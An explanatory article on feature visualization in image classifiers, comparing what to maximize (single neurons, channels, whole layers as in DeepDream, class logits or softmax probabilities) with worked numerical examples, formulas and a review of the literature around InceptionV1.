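# Choosing what to maximize in feature visualization: neurons, channels, directions, classes and combinations

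## What does it mean to maximize part of an image network?

Feature visualization is a way of studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks a quantity inside a trained network, such as the output of one internal unit, and a computer adjusts the pixels of an image until that quantity is large. The resulting picture gives a clue to what the unit responds to. The quantity is called the *objective* of the optimization. It can be any single number that the computer can calculate from the network's activations, which are the values its units take for a given image. The objective can be based on one unit, a whole layer, the score for "bell pepper", or a weighted mixture of several hundred units. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) treats this choice as the core question of the method and phrases it as "What do we want examples of?"

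### Activations, channels and class scores

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer is built from filters, which are small blocks of weights learned in training. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of an image 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, and a filter that covers 5 × 5 pixels in all three colours. At each position on the image, the layer multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 numbers underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant to get one number. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so it produces a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, and six filters produce six such grids.

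The six grids together form an *activation tensor*, a block of numbers with two spatial dimensions and a third for the filters. All the numbers from one filter make up a *channel*. One channel at one position is a *neuron*. The layer in the lecture therefore has 6 channels and 28 × 28 × 6 = 4,704 neurons. The six values at any single position, one per channel, form a vector, and the space of all such vectors is the layer's *activation space*. The next layer slides its own filters over the block as if it were an image with six colours.

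Between convolutions most networks apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. (An objective can also read a unit's value before this step.) At the far end, an image classifier produces one raw score per class, the *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

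Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Either a class's logit or its probability can serve as the objective, but the two differ because the probability also rises when other classes' logits fall.

### InceptionV1

Most of the examples in this field use InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which was built for that year's ImageNet competition in recognizing 1,000 classes of object. It takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. After a few ordinary convolutions come nine "inception" modules, named 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b (or mixed3a and so on). Each module runs filters of width 1, 3 and 5 side by side, together with a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, and joins the results into one tensor. Later modules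 have smaller grids and more channels. Module 4a outputs 14 × 14 positions by 512 channels, about 100,000 neurons, and module 5b outputs 7 × 7 positions by 1,024 channels. The network then averages over positions and applies a last set of weights and a softmax to produce the class probabilities.

This network has around 10,000 "unique neurons", according to Distill, the online journal that published much of the work on it. That figure counts each filter once, however many positions it covers. A group of people could go through that many by hand. The channel pictures in *Feature Visualization — Appendix* show, for example, textures in layer 3a, parts of objects in 4a, wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes in 4c, and mostly nonsensical collages in 5b.

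InceptionV1 is old, and Li and colleagues date the takeover of computer vision by transformers, a different kind of network, to 2021. But researchers still study InceptionV1 with new tools. One is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers and found curve detectors that researchers had missed when looking at neurons one by one. Activation maximization doesn't depend on convolutions. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran the same procedure on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and keeps a vector for each, so patches take the place of grid positions.

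A neuron's value depends only on a limited patch of the image, its *receptive field*. Pixels outside the patch have no effect on it, and optimization for that neuron alone leaves them as they were. With filters of width 3 that move one pixel at a time, a neuron in the first layer covers 3 pixels each way, a neuron in the second covers 5, and every further layer adds 2. The patch grows much faster when layers skip positions. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width for a neuron in layer $L$ as

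$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the step, in positions, by which layer $i$ moves its filter. Along InceptionV1's widest path, through the filters of width 5, this comes to 59 pixels in module 3a, 171 in 4a and 299 in 4c. The last figure is wider than the image; the excess falls on the border of zeros that the network adds around the edges. These are upper limits, though. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence over a neuron follows a bell curve and that the area that matters in practice is only a fraction of the theoretical one.

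### Gradient ascent on an image

Training a network means adjusting its weights while the images stay fixed. Feature visualization does the reverse: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The computer starts from random pixel values, runs the image through the network and reads off the objective. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which lists, for every pixel, how much the objective would rise per unit of increase in that pixel. It adds a small multiple of this gradient to the image and starts over. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the step as

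$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

with $x_t$ for the image after $t$ steps, $a$ for the objective and $\epsilon$ for the step size. The process stops when the objective passes some threshold or after a set number of steps. Olah and colleagues used 2,560.

A two-pixel image shows how this works. Suppose a unit multiplies the first pixel by 3 and the second by −4 and adds the results. The gradient is (3, −4) for every image. Starting at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the image moves to (0.3, −0.4), where the unit's value is 2.5, and then to (0.6, −0.8), where it is 5. The image becomes a scaled copy of the unit's weights. The pixel values can grow in magnitude without limit, so the problem has no solution unless the size of the image is constrained.

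Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, imposed just such a limit, and the modern method usually traces its origin to their report. They named the technique "activation maximization" and stated it as a search for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

that is, for the image $x$ of fixed length $\rho$ that gives unit $i$ in layer $j$ its highest value, with the network's weights $\theta$ held constant. Their networks were small and not convolutional, and learned without labels from handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or from 12 × 12 patches of natural images. After each gradient step they rescaled the image to the average length of the images in the dataset. They ran the search from nine random starting points per unit and, to their surprise, most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. They also fed each finished pattern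 to the other units and found that it was mostly specific to the unit they had made it for. The agreement between runs did not last. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and they suspected that larger images would be harder still.

*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) cites several earlier groups who applied much the same idea to the small networks of their day. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which credits Erhan and colleagues, was perhaps the first paper to apply it to a large modern convolutional network.

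Unconstrained gradient ascent on images of realistic size produces high-frequency noise that drives the unit to very high values but means nothing to a human viewer. Researchers counter this with regularizers, which penalize properties such as sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and with image parameterizations that adjust the image's frequency components instead of its pixels. They also shift, rotate and rescale the image by small random amounts before each step.

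A higher objective therefore does not mean a better picture. In the tutorial for Lucid, a software library for feature visualization, optimizing channel 476 of module 4a for 512 steps gives an objective of about 2,420 with no random transformations and about 1,196 with strong ones.

### Real images as an alternative

A simpler way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. These are called *dataset examples*. This method also requires choosing what to maximize, because the photographs have to be ranked by some number.

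Nguyen and colleagues list four drawbacks of searching a collection for the photographs that most activate a unit. The search requires many images, the most informative image may not be in the collection, a large set of top images is hard to summarize, and a photograph doesn't show which part of it activated the unit. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the cause could be the bird or the branch. Optimization helps with the last problem because it adds only what raises the objective, so a branch that merely tends to accompany birds should not appear. But Olah and colleagues point out that a photograph collection contains varied examples, including some that activate the unit weakly, whereas optimization generally produces one extreme example.

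*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that searching through photographs can turn up images that barely activate the unit, while optimization can produce images unlike anything natural. The paper proposes steering an image generator so that its output stays close to natural images while the unit's activation is high on average, and tests this on DINOv3, a recent vision model. It treats the choice of the "object of study" as separate from how to state the constraint and how to obtain the images, so a better image generator does not settle which part of the network to maximize.

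### One formula for most objectives

Most targets are cases of one formula from Mahendran and Vedaldi. Let $A(x)$ be a layer's activation tensor for the image $x$, and let $W$ be a tensor of the same shape, filled with weights the researcher chooses. The objective is their inner product, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by the weight in the same position.

$$\text{objective}(x) = \langle A(x), W \rangle = \sum_{p,\,c} A_{p,c}(x)\, W_{p,c}$$

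Here $p$ runs over positions and $c$ over channels. Mahendran and Vedaldi put a minus sign in front because they minimize, and they allow only weights of zero or more. The formula also works with negative weights, and the optimization lowers the activation of any unit that has one.

Take a layer with 2 × 2 positions and two channels, and suppose that some image produces these activations:

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
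|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 |

Different choices of $W$ turn the same eight numbers into different objectives:

| Target | Weights in $W$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron: channel 2, bottom left | 1 in that place, 0 elsewhere | 4 |
| Channel 2 | 1 for channel 2 at every position, 0 for channel 1 | 1 + 2 + 4 + 0 = 7 |
| Direction (0.6, 0.8), bottom left | 0.6 and 0.8 at that position, 0 elsewhere | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8 |
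| Direction (0.6, 0.8), everywhere | 0.6 for channel 1 and 0.8 for channel 2 at every position | 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.2 |

A *direction* is a weighted combination of channels, and a single channel is the special case with weights (1, 0) or (0, 1). The totals in the last column can't be meaningfully compared with one another because they depend on the number and size of the weights. Doubling every weight doubles the objective but doesn't change the best image, unless a regularizer is also used. The penalty then counts for half as much relative to the objective, so the best image can change. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore divide the objective by a constant based on the unit's highest value on a set of real photographs and the size of its receptive field.

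The formula also covers objectives that are not in the table. If the layer is the list of 1,000 logits, setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 selects a class. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes an objective that adds up the activations of the neurons that contributed to a prediction, so $W$ is 1 for those neurons and 0 for the rest. $W$ can also be the layer's activations on a photograph, in which case the optimization exaggerates whatever the layer detected there. The formula does not cover softmax probabilities, which are not weighted sums of activations, or the objective in *Probing the Probes* (2025), which divides the dot product by the length of the activation vector.

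The weights also determine the gradient. Raising an activation by 1 changes the objective by that activation's weight, so the backward pass starts from $W$ and carries it down to the pixels. An activation with weight zero can take any value without changing the objective. In the example, an image that raised channel 1 at the bottom left from 1 to 50 and changed nothing else would still score 4 on the one-neuron objective. The image is therefore evidence about the quantity in the objective and very little else. Nguyen and colleagues mention that an image that maximizes the output for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike and the objective doesn't penalize activating "impala".

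The same gap can make it hard to tell what a network has learned. When researchers maximize the "bell pepper" output, the picture often contains scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin and not the vegetable's shape. Or it may have learned the shape too, and the pieces appear because adding more of them is an easy way to raise the score and the objective has no term for whether they fit together. Nguyen and colleagues therefore leave the question open.

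## Should the target be one neuron, a channel or a whole layer?

*Feature Visualization* writes these three targets as slices of a layer's activation tensor:

| Target | Formula |
|---|---|
| Neuron | $\text{layer}_n[x, y, z]$ |
| Channel | $\text{layer}_n[:, :, z]$ |
| Layer | $\text{layer}_n[:, :, :]^2$ |

Here, $n$ is the layer index, $x$ and $y$ are the spatial position, $z$ is the channel index, and a colon means "all values of this index". The neuron's formula gives a single number, but for a channel or a layer, the software still has to add up or average the selected values.

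### One neuron

A neuron objective depends only on the neuron's receptive field, so whatever appears elsewhere in the image isn't evidence about the neuron. In module 3a of InceptionV1, the receptive field covers at most about 7% of an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The rest keeps its starting noise unless a regularizer smooths it away. If the optimization adjusts frequency components instead of pixels, the rest changes too, because each component is a wave that runs across the whole image.

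All the neurons in a channel share one filter, so in principle it shouldn't matter which position a researcher picks. Software usually picks the centre. This is the default in Lucent, a PyTorch counterpart of Lucid, according to its documentation page *Native Objectives*. A 14 × 14 grid has no exact centre, so Lucent takes the bottom right of the four central neurons.

The middle is the safest place because it is furthest from the padding, the border of zeros that lets filters be centered on edge positions. For a neuron in the corner of module 4a's grid, about three quarters of the receptive field lies outside the image, where the optimization can't change anything. The zeros may also raise or lower the activation by themselves.

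In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured this effect by feeding an all-zero image to a traffic-light detector and averaging the channels of each layer. Without padding, the image would give the same activation at every position. In the second layer, a frame one position wide already differed from the interior. The frame grew thicker with depth, and by the eighth layer it had begun to spread inwards. In one road scene, the detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of 7% because the light fell within an affected band. The score became high when the researchers shifted the scene up or down.

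Some filters seem to specialize in the border. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, compared each filter's activations along the four edges with its activations in the interior. They found 58 filters in GoogLeNet, 1.7% of those they examined, with distinctive activations at one or more edges. When they replaced the zero padding with a mirror image of the interior, the filters they show in detail no longer responded differently at the edge. One filter in ResNet-50 responded most distinctively one row in from the top. Its 3 × 3 window doesn't reach the padding from there, so the information about the border must have come from an earlier layer.

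For a filter like this, a picture made at the edge could differ a lot from one made in the middle. Using a position in the middle reduces the problem but may not remove it, because *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that boundary effects reach all regions of the input.

### A channel

The usual channel objective is the mean activation over all positions. Let $a(x)$ be the value of the central neuron for the image $x$, and let $T_p x$ be the same image shifted so that the content at position $p$ lands in the centre. Away from the borders, and for shifts by whole grid steps, the neuron at $p$ has the value $a(T_p x)$, because it applies the same filters to the same content. With $N$ positions, the objective is therefore

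$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_p a(T_p x)$$

The gradient of a channel objective is the average of $N$ copies of the single neuron's gradient, each shifted to a different position. Optimization therefore adds the same pattern everywhere at once, which fills the image with repeats. Lucent includes a question for its users about this difference, with the same answer that a channel produces repeated copies and a neuron produces a single instance.

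The copies have to share pixels, though. Neighbouring neurons in module 4a are 16 pixels apart and their receptive fields are up to 171 pixels wide, so a change that helps one neuron can hurt the next. The best image for the channel may then be one in which no single neuron does especially well. Suppose three images produce these activations in a channel with 3 × 3 positions:

| Image | Activations, row by row | Centre neuron | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
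|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one clear copy | 0 0 0 / 0 9 0 / 0 0 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| B, four weaker copies | 4 0 4 / 0 0 0 / 4 0 4 | 0 | 16 | 1.8 | 4 |
| C, a faint texture | 2 2 2 / 2 2 2 / 2 2 2 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 2 |

The sum and the mean put the images in the same order, with the faint texture first. Taking the maximum over positions puts the single clear copy first and the texture last. The maximum behaves like a neuron objective with no fixed position, because the gradient flows only through whichever neuron is currently strongest. The mean and the maximum pick different images when a pattern can't be repeated without weakening each copy. If the pattern is small enough to fit many times at full strength, an image full of perfect copies is best by both measures. When researchers rank photographs by a channel's activation, the mean likewise favours textures that fill the frame, while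 the maximum favours a single good instance.

*Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) writes the channel objective as a sum, while most libraries use the mean. On a 14 × 14 grid the sum is 196 times larger, so switching to the mean while keeping the regularizer's strength the same multiplies its weight relative to the objective by 196.

The result also depends on whether the software reads activations before or after ReLU. The channel examples in the Lucid tutorial read them before, when they can still be negative. If the eight zeros in image A had been −2 before ReLU, its sum would be −7 instead of 9. A pre-ReLU objective rewards removing whatever suppresses the unit as well as adding what excites it.

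A channel objective also includes positions at the edge of the grid. These make up 52 of the 196 positions in a 14 × 14 grid and 24 of the 49 in the 7 × 7 grids of InceptionV1's last modules. To avoid edge artifacts, Olah and colleagues pad the image by 16 pixels before each round of random shifts and rotations.

Little published evidence directly compares neuron and channel pictures. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, made both kinds for a 34-layer network, at depths where the receptive field was 11, 27 and 59 pixels wide. The neuron pictures resembled averages of the real image patches that activated the neuron. The channel pictures looked better but varied with the experimental conditions. The paper illustrates this with one channel at three depths and gives no measure of similarity, so this evidence is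 only suggestive.

It can also be unclear whether the repetition in a picture comes from the unit or from the objective. Zhu and Cangelosi found honeycombs, grids and other tilings in the middle layers of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and suggested that the tiling may help the network cope with changes of pose and scale. But averaging over positions would produce a honeycomb whether the unit detects a single hexagon or a whole honeycomb. Maximizing only the central neuron would help distinguish the two cases, provided its receptive field is large enough to hold several hexagons. If the unit detects a single hexagon, the picture should contain one hexagon and little else.

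Despite this ambiguity, Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of the images in their article. It requires no choice of position, and one picture represents a whole filter. Every part of the image also receives a gradient, so the pattern for a unit with a small receptive field fills the frame instead of a small patch in the middle. Little is lost for textures and other small patterns, but the neuron objective seems the better check for a unit that detects something large or something that should occur once, such as a face with a particular arrangement of parts.

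### A whole layer

The layer objective is also known as DeepDream, after code that Google released in July 2015. It adds up the squares of all the activations in a layer. With a factor of one half, which makes the derivative simpler, and with $i$ running over every neuron in the layer, the objective and its gradient are

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i A_i(x)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial x} = \sum_i A_i(x)\, \frac{\partial A_i}{\partial x}$$

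Each neuron's own gradient enters the sum multiplied by that neuron's present activation. A neuron at 4 has four times the influence of a neuron at 1, and a neuron at 0 has none. This amounts to using the layer's current activations as the weights $W$ and recomputing them at every step. (Keeping them fixed at their values for the original photograph gives a caricature instead.)

In *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a copy of the notebook that Google released, one line of code defines the whole objective by copying the activations to where the program stores the gradient. The notebook describes the objective as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The norm's gradient points in the same direction as the copied activations and differs only in length, which doesn't matter because the code rescales every step.

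Squaring favors strong responses most when changing a pixel raises one neuron's activation and lowers another's. Suppose two neurons have activations of 4 and 1, and that brightening a certain pixel by $x$ changes them to $4 + x$ and $1 - x$. The gradient of half the sum of squares is $(4 + x) - (1 - x) = 3 + 2x$, so the pixel gets brighter, and the gradient grows as it does. With a step size of 0.1, $x$ goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.66 and 1.09. After three steps the first neuron is at 5.09 and ReLU has set the second to zero. If the objective were the plain sum of the two activations, the gradient would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the pixel would not change. Squaring also changes which images score well. The sums of squares for images A, B and C in the table above are 81, 64 and 36, the reverse of their order by plain sum.

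In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published the first results of this method. They usually started from a photograph and summed up the objective as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" In their example, a cloud looks slightly like a bird, and each step changes the image to strengthen the bird-like activations until a detailed bird appears. Maximizing low layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produced complex features or whole objects. The network used for the cloud pictures had been trained mostly on images of animals, and it filled the clouds with animals, including hybrids such as a "Pig-Snail" and a "Dog-Fish".

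The starting photograph also affected what appeared. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. The researchers also applied the method repeatedly to its own output, zooming in slightly each time. After some rounds the original image no longer matters, and the process can start from random noise just as well. According to the notebook, some patterns then appear more often than others, as if many different images led to the same few end states.

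The notebook includes one way to influence which patterns appear, using a second picture as a guide. It runs the guide through the network and stores the activation vector at each position. For every position in the image being changed, it finds the guide vector that has the largest dot product with the image's own activation vector and uses that guide vector as the gradient. In the notebook's example, a photograph of flowers guides the changes to a photograph of the sky.

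The best-known finding in *Inceptionism* comes from maximizing a class rather than a layer. Starting from noise, Mordvintsev and colleagues made images for the class "dumbbell", and the dumbbells always appeared with a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network might never have been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This remains a plausible guess, because the post doesn't report a check of the training photographs. The images are good evidence that arms raise the dumbbell score. They don't show that the network would fail to recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor, which could be tested with photographs of one.

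The layer pictures are harder to interpret. Module 4c, the notebook's default, has about 100,000 neurons, and the finished image doesn't show which of them produced a given detail. A dog's face could come from a channel that detects dog faces or from separate channels for fur, eyes and snouts. A channel with generally large activations also gets more weight than one with small activations, whatever it detects. And since a neuron at zero has no influence, features that the starting image doesn't activate may never appear. Module 4c has channels whose pictures show wheels, for example, but a dream made from a photograph of the sky could lack wheels even though the layer can detect them.

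Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that the technique gives a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are, which seems about right. They also claimed that the techniques in their post, taken together, help check what a network has learned in training. The dumbbell images support that claim better than the layer pictures do. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) later contrasted DeepDream, which showed what was "interesting to the network", with newer pictures of what individual neurons do.

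### What current software offers

The default target in Lucent is a channel. A user who types a layer name and a channel number gets the mean of that channel, and Lucid accepts the same shorthand. Lucent also has an objective between neuron and channel, for a window of chosen width and height around one position, with optional weights on the channels. It has no built-in objective for a whole layer, so a user who wants DeepDream images has to write one.

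Libraries that do offer a layer objective often leave out the square. Salesforce's OmniXAI library maximizes the layer's average output, according to its guide *Feature visualization (Tensorflow)*. Xplique, a library for TensorFlow models, offers neuron, channel, layer and direction objectives, according to its *Feature Visualization* page. Its layer objective defaults to "magnitude", the mean of the absolute values, with the plain mean as the alternative. The two are identical after ReLU because no activation is negative.

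Even DeepDream tutorials maximize different objectives. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), a code example for the Keras library, uses squared activations from four layers of InceptionV3, a successor of InceptionV1, and gives the deeper layers more weight. It leaves out the two outermost positions on each side to avoid border artifacts. TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial takes the plain mean of each of two layers in the same network and adds the means. This gives every active neuron in a layer the same weight however strongly it responds, which removes the direct preference for strong responses that squaring creates. Both tutorials produce dreamlike pictures, so the general look doesn't depend on squaring, but the pictures show what increases slightly different measures of layer activity.

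Recent research code mostly averages or sums activations over positions. Zhu and Cangelosi do this for vision transformers too, choosing one entry in each patch's vector and aggregating it over all the patches. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies the channel objective to a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of a convolutional network. Each of the autoencoder's learned features has a value at every position, and the optimization maximizes the mean of these values on a 128 × 128 pixel image. It also penalizes bright pixels to keep the background dark. With this penalty, adding another copy of a pattern improves the objective only if it raises the mean by more than its pixels add to the penalty.

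## For a class, should the logit or the probability be maximized?

A class objective can use either the class's logit or its softmax probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used the logit. They trained a network on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and searched for

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

where $S_c(I)$ is the logit of class $c$ for the image $I$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large pixel values. The search started from an all-zero image, which in their setup stood for the average training photograph.

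*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* avoids maximizing the probability because the optimization can raise it by lowering the scores of other classes. The paper reports that maximizing the probability gave results that were "not visually prominent", but it gives no other details of the experiment. The L2 penalty on the image makes this result hard to interpret. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty on the best image for it can't exceed 1 either, while a logit has no such limit. If the experiment used the same $\lambda$ for both objectives, the penalty alone could have made the probability images faint.

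### How each objective weights the logits

Let $z_j$ be the logits and $p_k$ the softmax probability of the target class $k$. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives a third possible objective, the log-probability:

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The last term is called LogSumExp. Its derivative with respect to any logit $z_j$ is $p_j$, which gives the derivatives of $\log p_k$. Multiplying those by $p_k$ gives the derivatives of $p_k$.

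| Objective | Derivative for the target's logit | Derivative for another class's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit $z_k$ | $1$ | $0$ |
| Probability $p_k$ | $p_k(1 - p_k)$ | $-p_k\,p_j$ |
| Log-probability $\log p_k$ | $1 - p_k$ | $-p_j$ |

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0 and the first is the target, the target's probability is about 0.67. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is about (0.33, −0.24, −0.09). The negative entries together equal the positive one in total size, so the objective rewards lowering the other logits as much as raising the target's.

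The optimization could raise the first logit from 2 to 6, which would bring the probability to about 0.99. It could also leave that logit at 2 and lower the others to −3 and −4. The probability would be the same, although in the second case the image would contain no more evidence for the class than before. The logit objective would be 6 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Lowering the logits of other classes is useful when two classes look alike. Suppose an image gives "hartebeest" a logit of 20 and "impala" 22, with all other classes far below. The probability of "hartebeest" is then only 0.12, and the log-probability objective puts a weight of −0.88 on the "impala" logit. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues recommend maximizing the probability or its logarithm because the picture should contain only what is specific to the class. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to see what the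 network associates with a class, and for that purpose it matters less if another class shares those features.

The objectives also differ in how strongly they push on the target's logit as its probability changes:

| Probability of the target | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With 1,000 classes, a search that starts from noise may well begin near the first row, where the probability has almost no gradient. The log-probability has a strong gradient there, which fades only as the probability nears 1. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019), an attacker keeps optimizing images after the classifier has reached full confidence, and the target's logit keeps rising while the softmax output stays the same.

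### Is softmax merely hard to optimize through?

Maximizing the probability may also produce poor pictures because the gradient is tiny when the probability is low. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from logits, but in *Feature Visualization* they raise the possibility that softmax is simply hard to optimize through. Similarly, in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) suspected that the poor results came from badly conditioned optimization, not from the influence of the other classes' logits.

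If the probability works poorly because its gradient vanishes at the start, the log-probability should produce better pictures, since its gradient doesn't. Olah and colleagues tried the LogSumExp form, which researchers use to avoid this problem when making adversarial examples, but in their experience it didn't seem better than the raw probability. This favours Simonyan's explanation, since lowering the other classes' scores still raises the log-probability.

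This is weak evidence, though, because with an optimizer such as Adam, maximizing $p_k$ and maximizing $\log p_k$ should produce similar pictures whichever explanation is correct. The gradient of $p_k$ is the gradient of $\log p_k$ multiplied by $p_k$, so for any given image the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Such optimizers rescale their steps, which removes most of that difference.

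A more informative experiment would vary how much the other classes count. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, did something close to this. They used a classifier to steer a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Their objective multiplies the logits inside the LogSumExp term by a number $\tau$:

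$$z_k - \log \sum_j e^{\tau z_j}$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the log-probability. At $\tau = 0$ the second term is a constant, which leaves the plain logit. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, for which lower is better:

| $\tau$ | FID |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.20 |
| 0.8 | 5.62 |
| 0.7 | 5.45 |
| 0.5 | 5.27 |
| 0.3 | 5.30 |

At $\tau = 1$ the classifier's gradient faded over the last 50 of 250 steps, as the formula predicts once the probability is close to 1. At $\tau = 0.5$ the derivative for the target's logit can't fall below 0.5, and the outline of a dog in the paper's example became clearer in the gradient near the end. Giving the other classes less weight therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't settle why, because a smaller $\tau$ both reduces the reward for lowering other classes and keeps the gradient from vanishing. It is also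 unclear whether the result carries over to feature visualization without a diffusion model.

### Probabilities with a model of natural images

The best theoretical argument for the log-probability comes from *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. Suppose the aim is an image $x$ that is likely given the class $c$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log p(x) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so the optimization can ignore it. The first term measures how plausible the image is as a photograph of anything, and the second is the classifier's log-probability. Nguyen and colleagues turned this into an update with three adjustable step sizes:

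$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) + \epsilon_3 \eta$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the change to the image in one step, $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image, and $\eta$ is random noise that adds variety. To estimate the first gradient, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, they trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from its input. Its output minus its input, divided by the variance of the noise it was trained to remove, approximates this gradient. When they applied this method directly to pixels, it modelled photographs poorly and the search moved slowly. Their best version instead searches the internal code of an image generator. It produced 227 × 227 pixel images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, many of them nearly photorealistic.

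Older methods fit the same formula. Leaving out the $\log p(x)$ term treats every image as equally plausible, including the noise that unconstrained searches produce. Simonyan's penalty on pixel values amounts to assuming that pixels follow a bell curve around the average image, which rules out very little. With a good model of photographs, noise that suppresses the other 999 classes has a very low $p(x)$, so the easiest way to make "volcano" probable is usually to show a volcano.

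Olah and colleagues agree that a strong generative model can fix the problem with maximizing probabilities, and in that case they call probabilities "a very principled thing to optimize." But a realistic detail in the picture may then come from the generative model rather than the classifier.

Replacing the log-probability in the sum with the logit would also reward images that produce large logits for any class, because the logit equals the log-probability plus the LogSumExp of all the class logits.

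### What a single logit means

Adding 100 to every logit changes no probability, because the factor $e^{100}$ cancels in the softmax formula. Training a classifier on its probabilities therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, and a logit is meaningful only relative to the others. Adding a constant doesn't change the picture, because its gradient is zero. But the amount added can also vary from image to image, as long as it is the same for every class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding such a function can change a logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing any prediction.

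Two toy classifiers show how this affects activation maximization. Each takes a single number $x$ as its "image" and has two classes, A and B.

| | Logit of A | Logit of B | B minus A | Best $x$ for B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | $-(x+1)^2/2$ | $-(x-1)^2/2$ | $2x$ | 1 |
| Second classifier | $-x$ | $x$ | $2x$ | none, since the logit rises forever |

The difference between the logits is the same in both classifiers, so they give the same probabilities for every $x$. But maximizing the logit of B stops at 1 in the first classifier and never stops in the second, so the result depends on something that can't be determined from the predictions.

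*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a related problem on a convolutional network with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of a photograph that matter for a class. After the same amount was added to every logit, the heatmap based on logits no longer located a soccer ball correctly, while the one based on probabilities didn't change.

Ordinary training probably doesn't produce such extreme cases, but the shared part of the logits still varies with the image. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), which reconstructs images from their logits, found that a common offset reflects the image's contrast and sharpness. An optimization might therefore raise a logit partly by increasing contrast, even if this doesn't make the class more probable. This could be one reason logit pictures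 look more striking, although that is a guess.

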